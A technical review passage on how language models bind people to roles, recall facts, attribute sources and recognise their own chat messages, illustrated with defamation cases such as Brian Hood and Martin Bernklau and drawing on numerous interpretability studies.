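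Two control conditions narrow down the cause. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better than on the original sentences when the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"). The second version is passive and still has two people and one object in one sentence, but the model can record one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob", so it doesn't have to store both at the same word.

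An accuracy of 75% on this test may look like partial understanding, but a model can reach it by recording only one fact per object. Suppose it links each object only to the nearest subject and verb. It then has "Bob consumes food" and "Alice consumes drinks", and knows nothing about who prepares what. It answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on both questions about preparing, so its average is

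(100 + 100 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 75%.

Only scores well above 75% show that a model keeps both links. The scores also exclude answers that were neither of the two objects, which made up to 21% of the answers for some models.

Outsiders can't inspect the successful models, so it is unknown how they do it. They might store each subject and verb as a single unit, or record one of the two facts at the next token, such as the full stop. The test also required an immediate answer. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model that reasons in writing will often first rewrite the sentence as separate statements, which most models handled well.

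News reports sometimes use this construction. In the invented sentence "Hood exposed and his colleagues paid the bribes", "bribes" is the object of both verbs. A model that kept only the link between "paid" and "bribes" would capture who paid the bribes but not what Hood did about them. It would have to get his role from somewhere else, and "paid" is the only other verb in the sentence. This is speculation and doesn't explain ChatGPT's actual answers about Hood, but it shows how a model could lose half the information in a correct sentence and still produce a fluent answer.

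### When roles change during the story

Roles can change within a text. A prosecutor may drop a charge, or the accused may sue the accuser. A careful human reader might update who holds which role after each sentence, but two studies from 2026 suggest that models mostly do this only when a question is asked.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories about seven boxes, in which later sentences put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained two sets of probes at the last word of the question. One set had to find the box that held each object, and the other only had to say whether an object was in the box the question asked about. For objects that appeared in the story, the first set scored below 30% in CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 12%. The second set scored nearly 90%, where chance was 50%. So the model had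 gathered what it needed about one box when the question came up, without building a full picture of all the boxes. The probes also found no sign that it worked through the changes in order from layer to layer.

This method handles removals badly. When a sentence says that an object was removed from a box, the model marks the object as removed. Probes could find this mark at both the object and the box, but only erasing it at the object changed the answer. In effect, the model records that a jar is gone but not which box it was taken from. Standard tests don't reveal the problem because they never include two of the same object.

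Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of story in which the shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the answer wrongly left out an object.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it; the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and someone removes one | 56% | 27% |
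| Someone removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark brought the object back in about 60–75% of the failures in the first two stories, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. Erasing it worked less well in the third story, where the model also has to track which change came last.

Nobody in these stories has a legal role, but a case much like the second story could appear in court reports. Suppose two defendants face the same fraud charge and the prosecutor drops it for one of them. A model with this shortcut might stop mentioning fraud for the other as well, wrongly implying that both were cleared. This isn't a role reversal, but it comes from the same failure to tie a fact to a person.

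Exchanges of roles are closer to the subject. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models three boxes with one object each, told them to swap the contents of two boxes, and asked what was in one of them. A model could rewrite both links as soon as it reads about the swap. Alternatively, it could leave the original links in place and redirect the search when the question comes. If the swap concerns pairs 0 and 1, the redirection is

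*ρ*(0) = 1, *ρ*(1) = 0, *ρ*(2) = 2.

When asked about the first box, the model then starts with tag 0, changes it to tag 1, and retrieves the object with tag 1 from the original description.

The evidence favours redirection. Patching the full stop after the swap affected the answer about only one box, while patching the last token before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for 38 random heads. When the researchers changed the tag that one group of these heads used in its search, their attention moved mainly to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Llama models also redirected the search, but relied more on the tags at the earlier words than on the tag used in the search.

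If the redirection fails, the original link remains, so the model should give the role a person had at the start. For example, it would still identify someone as the accuser after they had become the defendant. Oh and Demberg tested only single swaps of one-word objects, and all the models except the smallest (71% correct) almost always got them right, so we don't yet know how often this error occurs in longer stories.

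### How models learn to bind

Models develop these tags during training, without anyone programming them in. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see when the tags appear. The networks were given sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to output "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and every sequence had new pairs.

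The researchers measured how much a network relied on tags by swapping them and counting how often the answer changed to match. When any token could be either a name or an attribute, the answer changed every time. When each token was always one or the other, it changed in 44% of cases. With only five different tokens, it changed in 23%. A much simpler network with no attention heads also learned to use tags, so varied training data seems to matter more than the network's design.

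Real text resembles the 44% condition in that "Boris" is nearly always a name. Large models still develop tags, presumably because real text varies in many other ways.

In a related experiment in the same study, networks learned to continue abstract patterns with less of this variety, because some or all tokens always had the same place in the pattern during training. When the researchers reversed the places, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if every token had had a fixed place, while those with 10,000 tokens did well. An ordinary test would have missed this difference, since the networks all did almost perfectly on new examples of the kind they were trained on. A name that always appears in one role in training texts, such as a reporter's in a byline, might similarly lead a model to tie the name to that role, but one name among millions is very different from a whole vocabulary.

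The ability to bind can appear suddenly during training. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model learned to do arithmetic with variables, which requires matching each letter to its number. The attention pattern that retrieves the right number emerged between training steps 5,300 and 5,400. Larger models may rely on shortcuts for much longer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four OLMo-2 models on a related task, comparing two entities. All four relied first on how frequent the entities were and then on their positions. The models with 13 and 32 billion weights eventually learned to compare the relevant values, but those with 1 and 7 billion did not.

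These results concern models that never learned to bind properly. A trained model can also form a link and then fail to use it. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines whether researchers can detect and repair such errors in lists of eight pairs.

### Neighbours in a list and partners in an event

In experiments by Kersten and colleagues, people accepted a woman in the wrong role slightly more often when the role came from her own event than when it came from a different one. The similarity to models that pick a neighbour's role is weaker than it looks.

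In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, each statement usually has its own person, so a model that selects the neighbour has taken its answer from a different statement. This error corresponds to the exchanges between events in the human experiments, which fooled people less than exchanges within an event. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how distance in a list affects models' answers. Kersten and colleagues compared the same event with different events, but did not compare near events with distant ones, so their results can't show whether distance affects people similarly.

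The sentences with two subjects and one object come closer because they put two people in one statement. Many models confused the two far more often in these sentences than when each person had a separate sentence. Both humans and models therefore make more wrong links when two people share an event or a sentence. The causes seem to differ, though. Models did much better when the object came first, even though the same two people still shared a sentence. Their difficulty depends on whether one word has to carry two links, and a silent clip of one woman putting a jacket on another has no such word. The sizes also differ, since sharing an event raised human errors by a few percentage points, while some models were close to guessing.

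Other similarities are only analogies so far. Using probes, Tang and colleagues could identify very accurately which objects a story had mentioned, even where they could not identify which box held each one. Similarly, a person may find a woman and an action familiar but not recall whether she performed it. The model, however, later retrieved the links between objects and boxes when the task required them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compare people's better memory for the beginning and end of a series with a signal in the models that is weak in the middle of a list. The human pattern affects what people remember, but the models have two other signals that usually correct the weak one.

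The tasks also differed in a basic way, because the people answered from memory while the models still had the whole text in their context.

A fairer comparison would give a model written versions of the 48 clips and then ask about exchanges within an event and exchanges between events. If models err as people do, they should accept exchanges within an event more often, wherever the events appear in the list. If order of mention is responsible, errors should also increase between adjacent events, especially in the middle of the list.

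## How models recall a person's role from training

When a model has no news report to consult, it must link the name "Brian Hood" to a role using only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Most research on factual recall uses simpler facts, such as which city a landmark is in, so applying its findings to roles involves some inference.

### From a name to an answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which such a fact becomes available. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle". They ran each prompt again with random noise obscuring the name. In a third run, they kept the noise but replaced a single internal vector with its value from the first run.

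The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. The name produces a vector *k*, the key, and the layer's weights *W* turn it into a vector *v* that contains facts about the subject:

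*W* *k* ≈ *v*.

To test this, they changed *W* slightly so that a subject's key produced a different fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the name in a prompt to the model's answer. They used GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps.

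1. The early layers enrich the name. At its last token, the vector comes to favour many words associated with the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Removing the early feed-forward outputs cut the share of such words by about 88%.
2. The relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking the last token's attention to everything except the name lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%.
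3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the answer from the enriched name. Blocking attention to the name lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

The third step narrows the possible answers considerably. In the name's own vector, the final answer ranked only about thousandth among all words on average. In 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer ranked it first.

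Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by counting a word as an attribute of a subject if it appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, whatever the relation between them. A court reporter's name could therefore score highly for "abuse" and "confessed" even if nothing in the vector encodes that he only reported on the cases. Enrichment adds attributes associated with a name, and later steps have to select the ones that are true of the person.

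### What later research has changed

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) supports this order of steps with patching tests on four models with up to 8 billion weights. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. Copying the last token's vector from the Japan prompt into the France prompt in the middle layers tended to produce "French", while copying it in the late layers tended to produce "Japanese". So in the middle layers, that vector specified what kind of fact to give but not yet which country it was about. The relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the country did, although information about the country was available at its own token from the start.

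The idea that each fact is stored in a particular layer has held up less well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call it simplistic and misleading. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process her name for the model to answer "German". In the other layers, they replaced the activations for her name with those for someone with a different mother tongue. Llama 3.1 8B needed about six layers on average and Qwen3 8B about eight, and these layers were often not next to each other.

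In over 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same fact. It isn't clear whether the models use these alternatives during normal operation. Still, the result weakens the argument from editing, because a successful edit may have changed a step required to recall the fact rather than the place where the model stores it.

Models also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. According to a review in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), several mechanisms contribute to an answer and their effects add up.

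The revision most relevant to roles concerns facts that depend on circumstances. A person can be a whistleblower in one affair and a defendant in another, just as a country can have different leaders in different years. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how four open models answer questions that specify a year. The year affected the answer by two routes. It changed the vector at the subject's name, and information about it reached the end of the prompt directly, where feed-forward layers used it to favor the answer that was correct for that year. The models used both routes for most questions. In this kind of recall, the model has to choose between competing facts about the same subject. If events work like years, a question that names no event gives the model little basis for that choice.

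### When a common association wins

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that a model can produce false statements from training data in which every sentence is true. If a question contains several conditions, the model may answer as if one of them were absent.

The same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its leading example is a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". In general, suppose a common type of statement *a* and a rarer type *b* share most of their words and differ only in the parts *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ. The relative error rate is

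*R* = *P*(answer *a* | shared words, *x*ᵦ) / *P*(answer *a* | shared words, *x*ₐ).

When *R* is 0, the model never gives the common answer to the rare question. When *R* is 1, it gives that answer equally often to both questions, so the words that distinguish them make no difference.

The researchers trained models on artificial data in which type *a* was between 2 and 100 times as frequent as type *b*. The error rate rose with the logarithm of this ratio *m*/*n*:

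*R* = *α* log(*m*/*n*) + constant.

Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The error rate rose in the same way as the whole prompt became longer relative to its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven specifies a singer. The part of a prompt that distinguishes a reporter from a defendant may be equally short.

Larger models made more of these errors, but the comparison included only models with up to 13 billion parameters and kept the imbalance in the data fixed. Larger commercial models also learn from more text, which may include the rare fact more often, so the result doesn't mean that today's largest chatbots are the most prone to these errors.

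Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe the competition between individual words. They define the association between a group of words *s* in the input and a phrase *o* in the output as

*Ψ*(*o*, *s*) = log [ *P*(*o* | *s*) / *P*(*o*) ].

The association between *s* and *o* is positive if *s* makes *o* more likely. If the groups of words act independently, the log-probability of a phrase is its baseline plus the sum of these associations. A false phrase is more likely than the true one when its total is higher.

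One of their examples involves a singer whose name starts with "El". Adding that he had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for the film. The association with the film's title raised the probability despite the denial that he had watched it.

To test how reliable such triggers are, Sun and colleagues searched each prompt for the half of its tokens most strongly linked to a false output, then put those tokens into otherwise different text. The same falsehood recurred 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B and 46.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tokens chosen by the best standard method reproduced it 27.5% and 19.8% of the time. Their method's rates were lower, at 17% and 29%, for prompts about biographies, the category closest to role reversal, so short triggers explain errors about people less well than some other errors.

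Olmo's training data are public, so the researchers could also count how often the trigger words and the false phrase appeared in the same document. The more often they appeared together, the more reliably the trigger words led the model to reproduce the false phrase, with a correlation of 0.72. A reporter's byline likewise appears in the same document as the crimes the article describes.

### From a byline to a conviction

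These findings suggest how a model could describe Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as a convict even if its training data contained no false statements about him. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that Copilot's answers about him came from its weights.

The training data would have included many trial reports with his name at the top. The name is then part of the context when the model learns to predict "abuse", "defendant" and "confessed" further down. Enrichment would later bring up these words whenever somebody typed his name. Only a few texts might say outright that he was a journalist.

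Bernklau typed only his name and town, so the second step would help little. A question such as "Which newspaper did he write for?" would steer the model towards his job by specifying a relation. Without such a question, the model has to supply the relation itself. In its training data, a person whose name appears among crime words is usually the accused, so "was charged with" would be a more common continuation than "reported on".

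A model could choose the wrong role even if the name by itself makes the right one more likely. Suppose, for example, that the two phrases have the same baseline probability and the model has already written something about an abuse trial in Tübingen.

| Association with | "reported on the trial" | "was on trial" |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 2 | 1 |
| The crime words already in the answer | 1 | 3 |
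| Total | 3 | 4 |

If the model used only the name, the correct phrase would be about 2.7 times (*e*¹) as likely as the false one. Including the crime words reverses that ratio.

This adds to Simon Thorne's explanation, which accounted for the crimes in the answers but not for the role they gave Bernklau. The association would explain the crimes, and the usual role of people named near such words would explain his role. A similar explanation might work for Hood, since most people whose names appear near "bribes" and "prison" in the news are suspects. But articles about Hood stated his role outright, so the common pattern would have had to override a fact in the model's training data rather than supply a missing one.

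Researchers could test the hypothesis on Olmo, because they can search its training data. They could choose court reporters whose names appear mainly in bylines, and sports reporters with about as many bylines, then ask Olmo who each person is without giving it a search tool. If the hypothesis is right, Olmo's answers should attribute crimes to the court reporters more often than to the sports reporters. They should do so less often for court reporters whom more of the training texts call journalists. Equal rates for both groups, or a failure to identify the reporters, would count against the hypothesis.

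A controlled experiment would train small models on invented court reports and vary the ratio of bylines to sentences that state the reporter's job. If overshadowing is the cause, errors should rise with the logarithm of that ratio. Probing and patching could then locate the fault. If a probe can read "journalist" from the name's vector but the model still answers "defendant", the model learned the right role but failed to select it. If replacing the court reporter's vector with a sports reporter's removes the accusation, the name's vector helped to cause it.

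### Facts that work in one direction

Training can also leave a model able to recall a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*"), and others gave the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. No celebrity appeared in both sets, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out, so the model could not learn the missing order from the other set. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

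| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For facts that put the name first, the researchers also checked whether the model had learned something too weak to show in its answers. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help.

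A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given one of these parents and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Part of this gap arises because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first. The researchers also didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so the experiment with invented celebrities is better evidence.

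*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to the left-to-right design of most models. Because later words can't affect the vector at a name, the model links a fact to the name and whatever precedes it, but forms no corresponding link at the other end of the statement. Diffusion models don't have this restriction because they fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The training method also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one of the reversed tasks for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama.

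The reversal curse and role reversal are different errors, despite their similar names. A model that has read that Brian Hood exposed the bribery shows the reversal curse if it can complete "Brian Hood exposed" but can't answer "Who exposed the bribery?" The question changes the order of the sentence but not Hood's role, and the model fails to retrieve him. In a role reversal, the model does give an answer about Hood, but says he paid the bribes. Berglund and colleagues' experiments did not make a model swap a director with her film's critic, or a mother with her son.

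The curse could still contribute to a role reversal by making the correct role harder to retrieve. News articles often put a job before a name, as in "court reporter Martin Bernklau", so a model learns to get from the job to the name. It may not learn the opposite link, which it needs when somebody types the name. But when a byline appears at the top of an article, the model does learn a link from the name to the crimes described below it. Word order could thus make the harmful association easier to retrieve than the fact that corrects it. This is also untested, but the experiment with invented court reports could test it by placing the job before the name in some articles and after it in others.

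Well-known facts tend to appear in both orders, so the reversal curse should mostly affect obscure ones, such as a local reporter's profession. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the whole internet would not remove the curse, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

### Is the reversal curse a binding problem?

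Berglund and colleagues also found that models can easily reverse a fact when it's in their context. The tags that link names to attributes within a text therefore don't prevent the reversal curse, which concerns lasting links in the weights. Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that these lasting links also have a binding problem.

Wang and Sun first took names out of the task. Each invented person was a single unit with its own vector, and the facts were pairs like "*a*'s wife is *b*" and "*b*'s husband is *a*". The models trained on both directions for one group of people and only one direction for another, then had to supply the missing direction. They scored 0.81 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the right person always ranked first and 0.5 would mean the right person always ranked second. An ordinary model can therefore learn to reverse facts. When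 Wang and Sun gave each person a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, accuracy dropped to 0.0%.

They propose two reasons. The first is inconsistency. A model builds a representation of a person it reads about in its lower layers, and a representation of a person it is about to name in its upper layers. Nothing forces these two to match. What the model learns about Mary Stone when it reads her name may then be unavailable when it is about to write her name. (Wang and Sun speak of a person switching roles here, but they mean the roles of input and output, not parts in an event.)

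The second reason is entanglement. Names share tokens, so learning about one person also changes the representation of another. Let *α* and *β* be the activations that two names produce in a feed-forward layer. If a training step on the first person pushes that person's vector in direction *g*, the changes in the two vectors are

Δ*a* = *η* ‖*α*‖² *g*

Δ*b* = *η* (*α* · *β*) *g*,

where *η* is the size of the step. If the activations are equally long, the second person's vector moves by the cosine similarity of the two names times as much as the first person's. With a similarity of 0.3, a fact about one person shifts the other by 30% as much.

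To test the first reason, Wang and Sun had models predict the next person's representation instead of the next word, so that the input and output versions of each person matched. The models then learned to reverse facts, but did worse when they had more layers or when more people shared each part of a name. With 20 people sharing each part, some deeper models scored almost zero. A special memory layer that keeps the names apart improved the results considerably. It did not help a model that still predicted words, so the mismatch between input and output versions seems to be the first obstacle.

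These experiments are good evidence that the two problems can cause the curse in small models with artificial names. The remedy also required the researchers to specify where the model represented people, so it isn't yet a general solution.

Neither problem makes a model swap two people's roles. Entanglement fits the case of Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle, whose names are nearly identical, much better than that of Bernklau, whose name need not resemble any defendant's. Inconsistency may matter more for role reversal, because it could keep what a model learned about Hood from affecting how it completes "The bribes were paid by".

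### Whether training keeps a record of sources

A witness who is unsure where she saw a man can think back to the occasion. A model that answers from its weights has no occasion to think back to. Each batch of training text changes the weights slightly, and in simplified form

final weights = starting weights + change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*.

Training combines the effects of different articles in the model's weights without keeping a record of each article. Two articles that push the weights in the same direction leave one stronger tendency, with no record that it came from both.

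Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but can't remember learning it. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge semantic memory, and it resembles a model's factual recall more closely than eyewitness memory does. But people can often remember how they learned a recent or unusual fact, such as by reading an obituary, whereas ordinary training gives a model no separate memory of learning any fact.

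The evidence from citations fits this. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models without a search tool invented 86% to 91% of their references and misattributed 24% to 46% of the few that existed. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, but Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a newer model, still cited less reliably than smaller models trained to cite sources.

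A model can learn to keep some record of its sources if the training text identifies them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 artificial documents. Each document had an identifier and contained facts about at least two invented people, such as where they had studied. The researchers then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite a document, and tested it on the other half.

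The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could hardly cite documents from the second half. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model cited the right document for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. A single identifier at the end also worked if the model first recited the rest of the document. A byline usually appears once, at the top, which suggests that a model wouldn't learn from it who reported each fact.

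Khalifa and colleagues also had to prevent a kind of source confusion during training. Developers commonly pack several documents into one training sequence, which lets the model attend from one document to another. When the researchers allowed this in early experiments, the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.

Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers instead of artificial biographies, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of each document let the model cite passages it had memorised word for word, but seldom facts it had to paraphrase or combine. They then also trained the model to recall a document's facts from its title and the title from a fact, which improved citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. Training in both directions worked best, as one would expect from the reversal curse.

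A trained identifier is the kind of source label that human memory seems to lack. People infer a source from details, but a model without the identifier has few details to use. The label may also be wrong, since the model in both studies could still choose the wrong document even though it could choose only from existing ones and so could not invent one.

Better recall of sources doesn't necessarily mean better recall of facts. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model answered 80.9% of questions correctly without identifiers and 88.8% with one after every sentence. With random numbers as identifiers, it answered 95.9% correctly, but correct citations fell to 39.8%, so the improvement in answers may not come from knowing the source. The questions were also limited to one person's birthplace, university or employer, and none involved two people in the same event. A model could cite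 the right article about the bribery scandal and still wrongly say that Hood paid the bribes.

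## How models judge who said something

A model that recalls a fact from its weights usually has no record of who stated it. In a conversation, however, a chatbot's context contains the user's messages and the model's own replies, with special markers that label who wrote each one. The model could therefore judge who said something by reading the label. According to the source-monitoring framework, human memories have no such labels.

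### A word-pair test for models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a task from research on human reality monitoring. The user's message contains either a pair of words, such as "bread" and "butter", or one word and a blank. The model has to copy the second word if there is one and make one up if there isn't. It then labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

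The model writes the second word in its own reply either way, so it can't get the answer from the marker on that reply and has to check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank.

The researchers tested Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, a variant of each that works better with less precise weights, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and the larger Llama 4. They arranged the conversation in three ways. In the first, the model did everything in a single reply, with a new conversation for each pair. In the second, it did the steps one at a time over four messages. In the third, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to judge where the second had come from.

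In the first two arrangements, every model identified all of its own words correctly. This is weak evidence of memory for sources, because the blank was still in a recent message. Most models also leaned towards answering "internal", which raised their scores on their own words.

Accuracy for supplied words ranged from about chance to 100%. Most of this variation came from what the researchers call reading hallucinations, in which the model fails to copy the supplied word. Gemma 3 12B did this with 63% of supplied words when it had to do the whole task in one reply. Given "bread" and "butter", it might write "loaf" and then label that word as its own. The researchers counted this as an error, although the model had generated "loaf". When models copied the word correctly, they nearly always identified its source correctly too.

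The exception was Gemma 3 12B in the second arrangement. It miscopied only 10% of the supplied words but gave the right source for just 54% of those it copied correctly.

### What changed after a delay

In the third arrangement, without feedback, the models were right about 76% of supplied words and 38% of their own. These averages look like good memory for one source and poor memory for the other, but a model that always answered "external" would score 100% and 0% without remembering anything. To separate memory from such a preference, Ranjan and colleagues calculated

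*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of its own words that a model calls its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations. If the two shares are equal, *d′* is zero and the answers contain no information about the source.

Most models had a *d′* near zero. One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Much of the gap between 76% and 38% therefore comes from a tendency to answer "external". Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a *d′* of 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones. A *d′* of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model with no preference for either answer.

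Reading hallucinations explain little of this failure. Even when the models had copied a supplied word correctly, they identified its source only 79% of the time, compared with 76% overall. Part of the failure might be technical, because the experiment used the software's default maximum context length. A conversation longer than this limit would lose some of its text, and the model would have to guess about word pairs it could no longer read.

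In half the runs, each new message stated whether the model's previous answer was right. With this feedback, accuracy was about 57% for both supplied words and the model's own words. Without it, the models favored the answer "external", but their average accuracy across the two types of words was also about 57%. Overall, the feedback removed this preference without making the models better at telling the sources apart.

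But individual models changed in opposite directions. On the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 improved to a *d′* of 2.3, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, equivalent to about 32% correct without a preference for either answer. Gemma's answers were related to the true source, but it tended to name the wrong one. It may have repeated the correct source of the previous word, which the feedback had named. But with five words of each kind in random order, that strategy would still be right about 44% of the time, so it can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has examined the model's internals to find out what happened.

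After the delay, the models' confidence also stopped indicating whether they were right. In the first two arrangements, models were more confident when they were right. In the third, their average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong answers. It was slightly higher for right answers without feedback and for wrong answers with feedback.

With feedback on the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 was the most accurate model, but it tended to be less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one only about 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. This happened because its confidence differed between supplied words and its own. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

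### The same kind of test in people

People also make the models' most common error. In *Monitoring what is real*, 45 adults saw or heard familiar pairs such as "bacon and eggs", or completed them in their minds. They recognized the words they had imagined better than those they had been given, scoring 90% and 83%. But when they misjudged a word's source, they were more likely to say they had perceived a word they had imagined than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember coming up with a word, and credit it to somebody else when they don't.

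Feedback helps people more clearly than it helped the models. In *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) found that people judged the source of imagined words better when they received feedback on accuracy rather than speed. The accuracy feedback also made their confidence in those judgments more informative.

The table compares these human findings with the models' results in the third arrangement. Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier human experiment, but the procedures and numbers of trials differed, so only the overall patterns are comparable.

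| | People | Models after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the sources apart | Well above chance | Near chance without feedback, except Llama 3.3 |
| More common error | Calling their own words supplied | The same without feedback; no difference on average with it |
| Where confidence is more informative | Supplied words | Supplied words, in the runs where it could be calculated |
| Feedback on accuracy | Better source judgments and confidence for imagined words | More accurate on their own words, less accurate on supplied ones; confidence less informative |
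| Closely related words | More false memories | Little effect on source judgments |

Ranjan and colleagues think the models' advantage for supplied words supports the source-monitoring framework, which says that perceived events leave more sensory and contextual detail in memory. The result seems to support the framework less than they suggest, because the framework explains how people tell sources apart, and most of these models could hardly do so. Supplied words and a model's own words also both reach it as tokens, so the supplied words have no extra colour or sound. A preference for answering "external" could come from the wording of the question or from training.

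### Reading the label or guessing from the text

All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models, including newer ones, on a simpler problem. They put the same neutral text in a message marked as the model's own, the user's or the system's (the operator's instructions), then asked the model who had written it. The model could identify the writer only from the marker and its formatting.

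Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was marked as its own and at most 0.07 otherwise. But only seven of the 25 models showed a gap of at least ten percentage points, a modest standard for recognising their own messages. Thirteen models, including those seven, had an internal representation that distinguished their own messages from others, but the other six didn't use it to answer the question.

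The researchers then edited this representation in six of the seven models. When they replaced the internal values of a message marked as the model's own with those of a user's message, the model almost stopped claiming to have written it. The opposite edit made models claim messages marked as the user's, though the size of the effect varied widely. Neither edit damaged the models' ability to report the last number in the message or to multiply two numbers.

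The same information affects what some models do even when nobody asks about authorship. In a guessing game, one message stated that its writer would choose a secret number. The model should have waited for a guess if the message was marked as its own, and made a guess if it was marked as the user's. Changing the model's internal representation of authorship shifted which part it played.

Some models use a label to judge who wrote a message, but a small change in formatting can disrupt their answers. Qwen's chat format adds an empty reasoning section to the model's own messages. When Li and colleagues removed it, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model had to answer immediately. Success on the authorship question was also unrelated to scores on a test of graduate-level science, so a more capable model may not be better at recognising its own messages. Because the question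 came right after the message, the study doesn't show whether newer models would do better after a delay.

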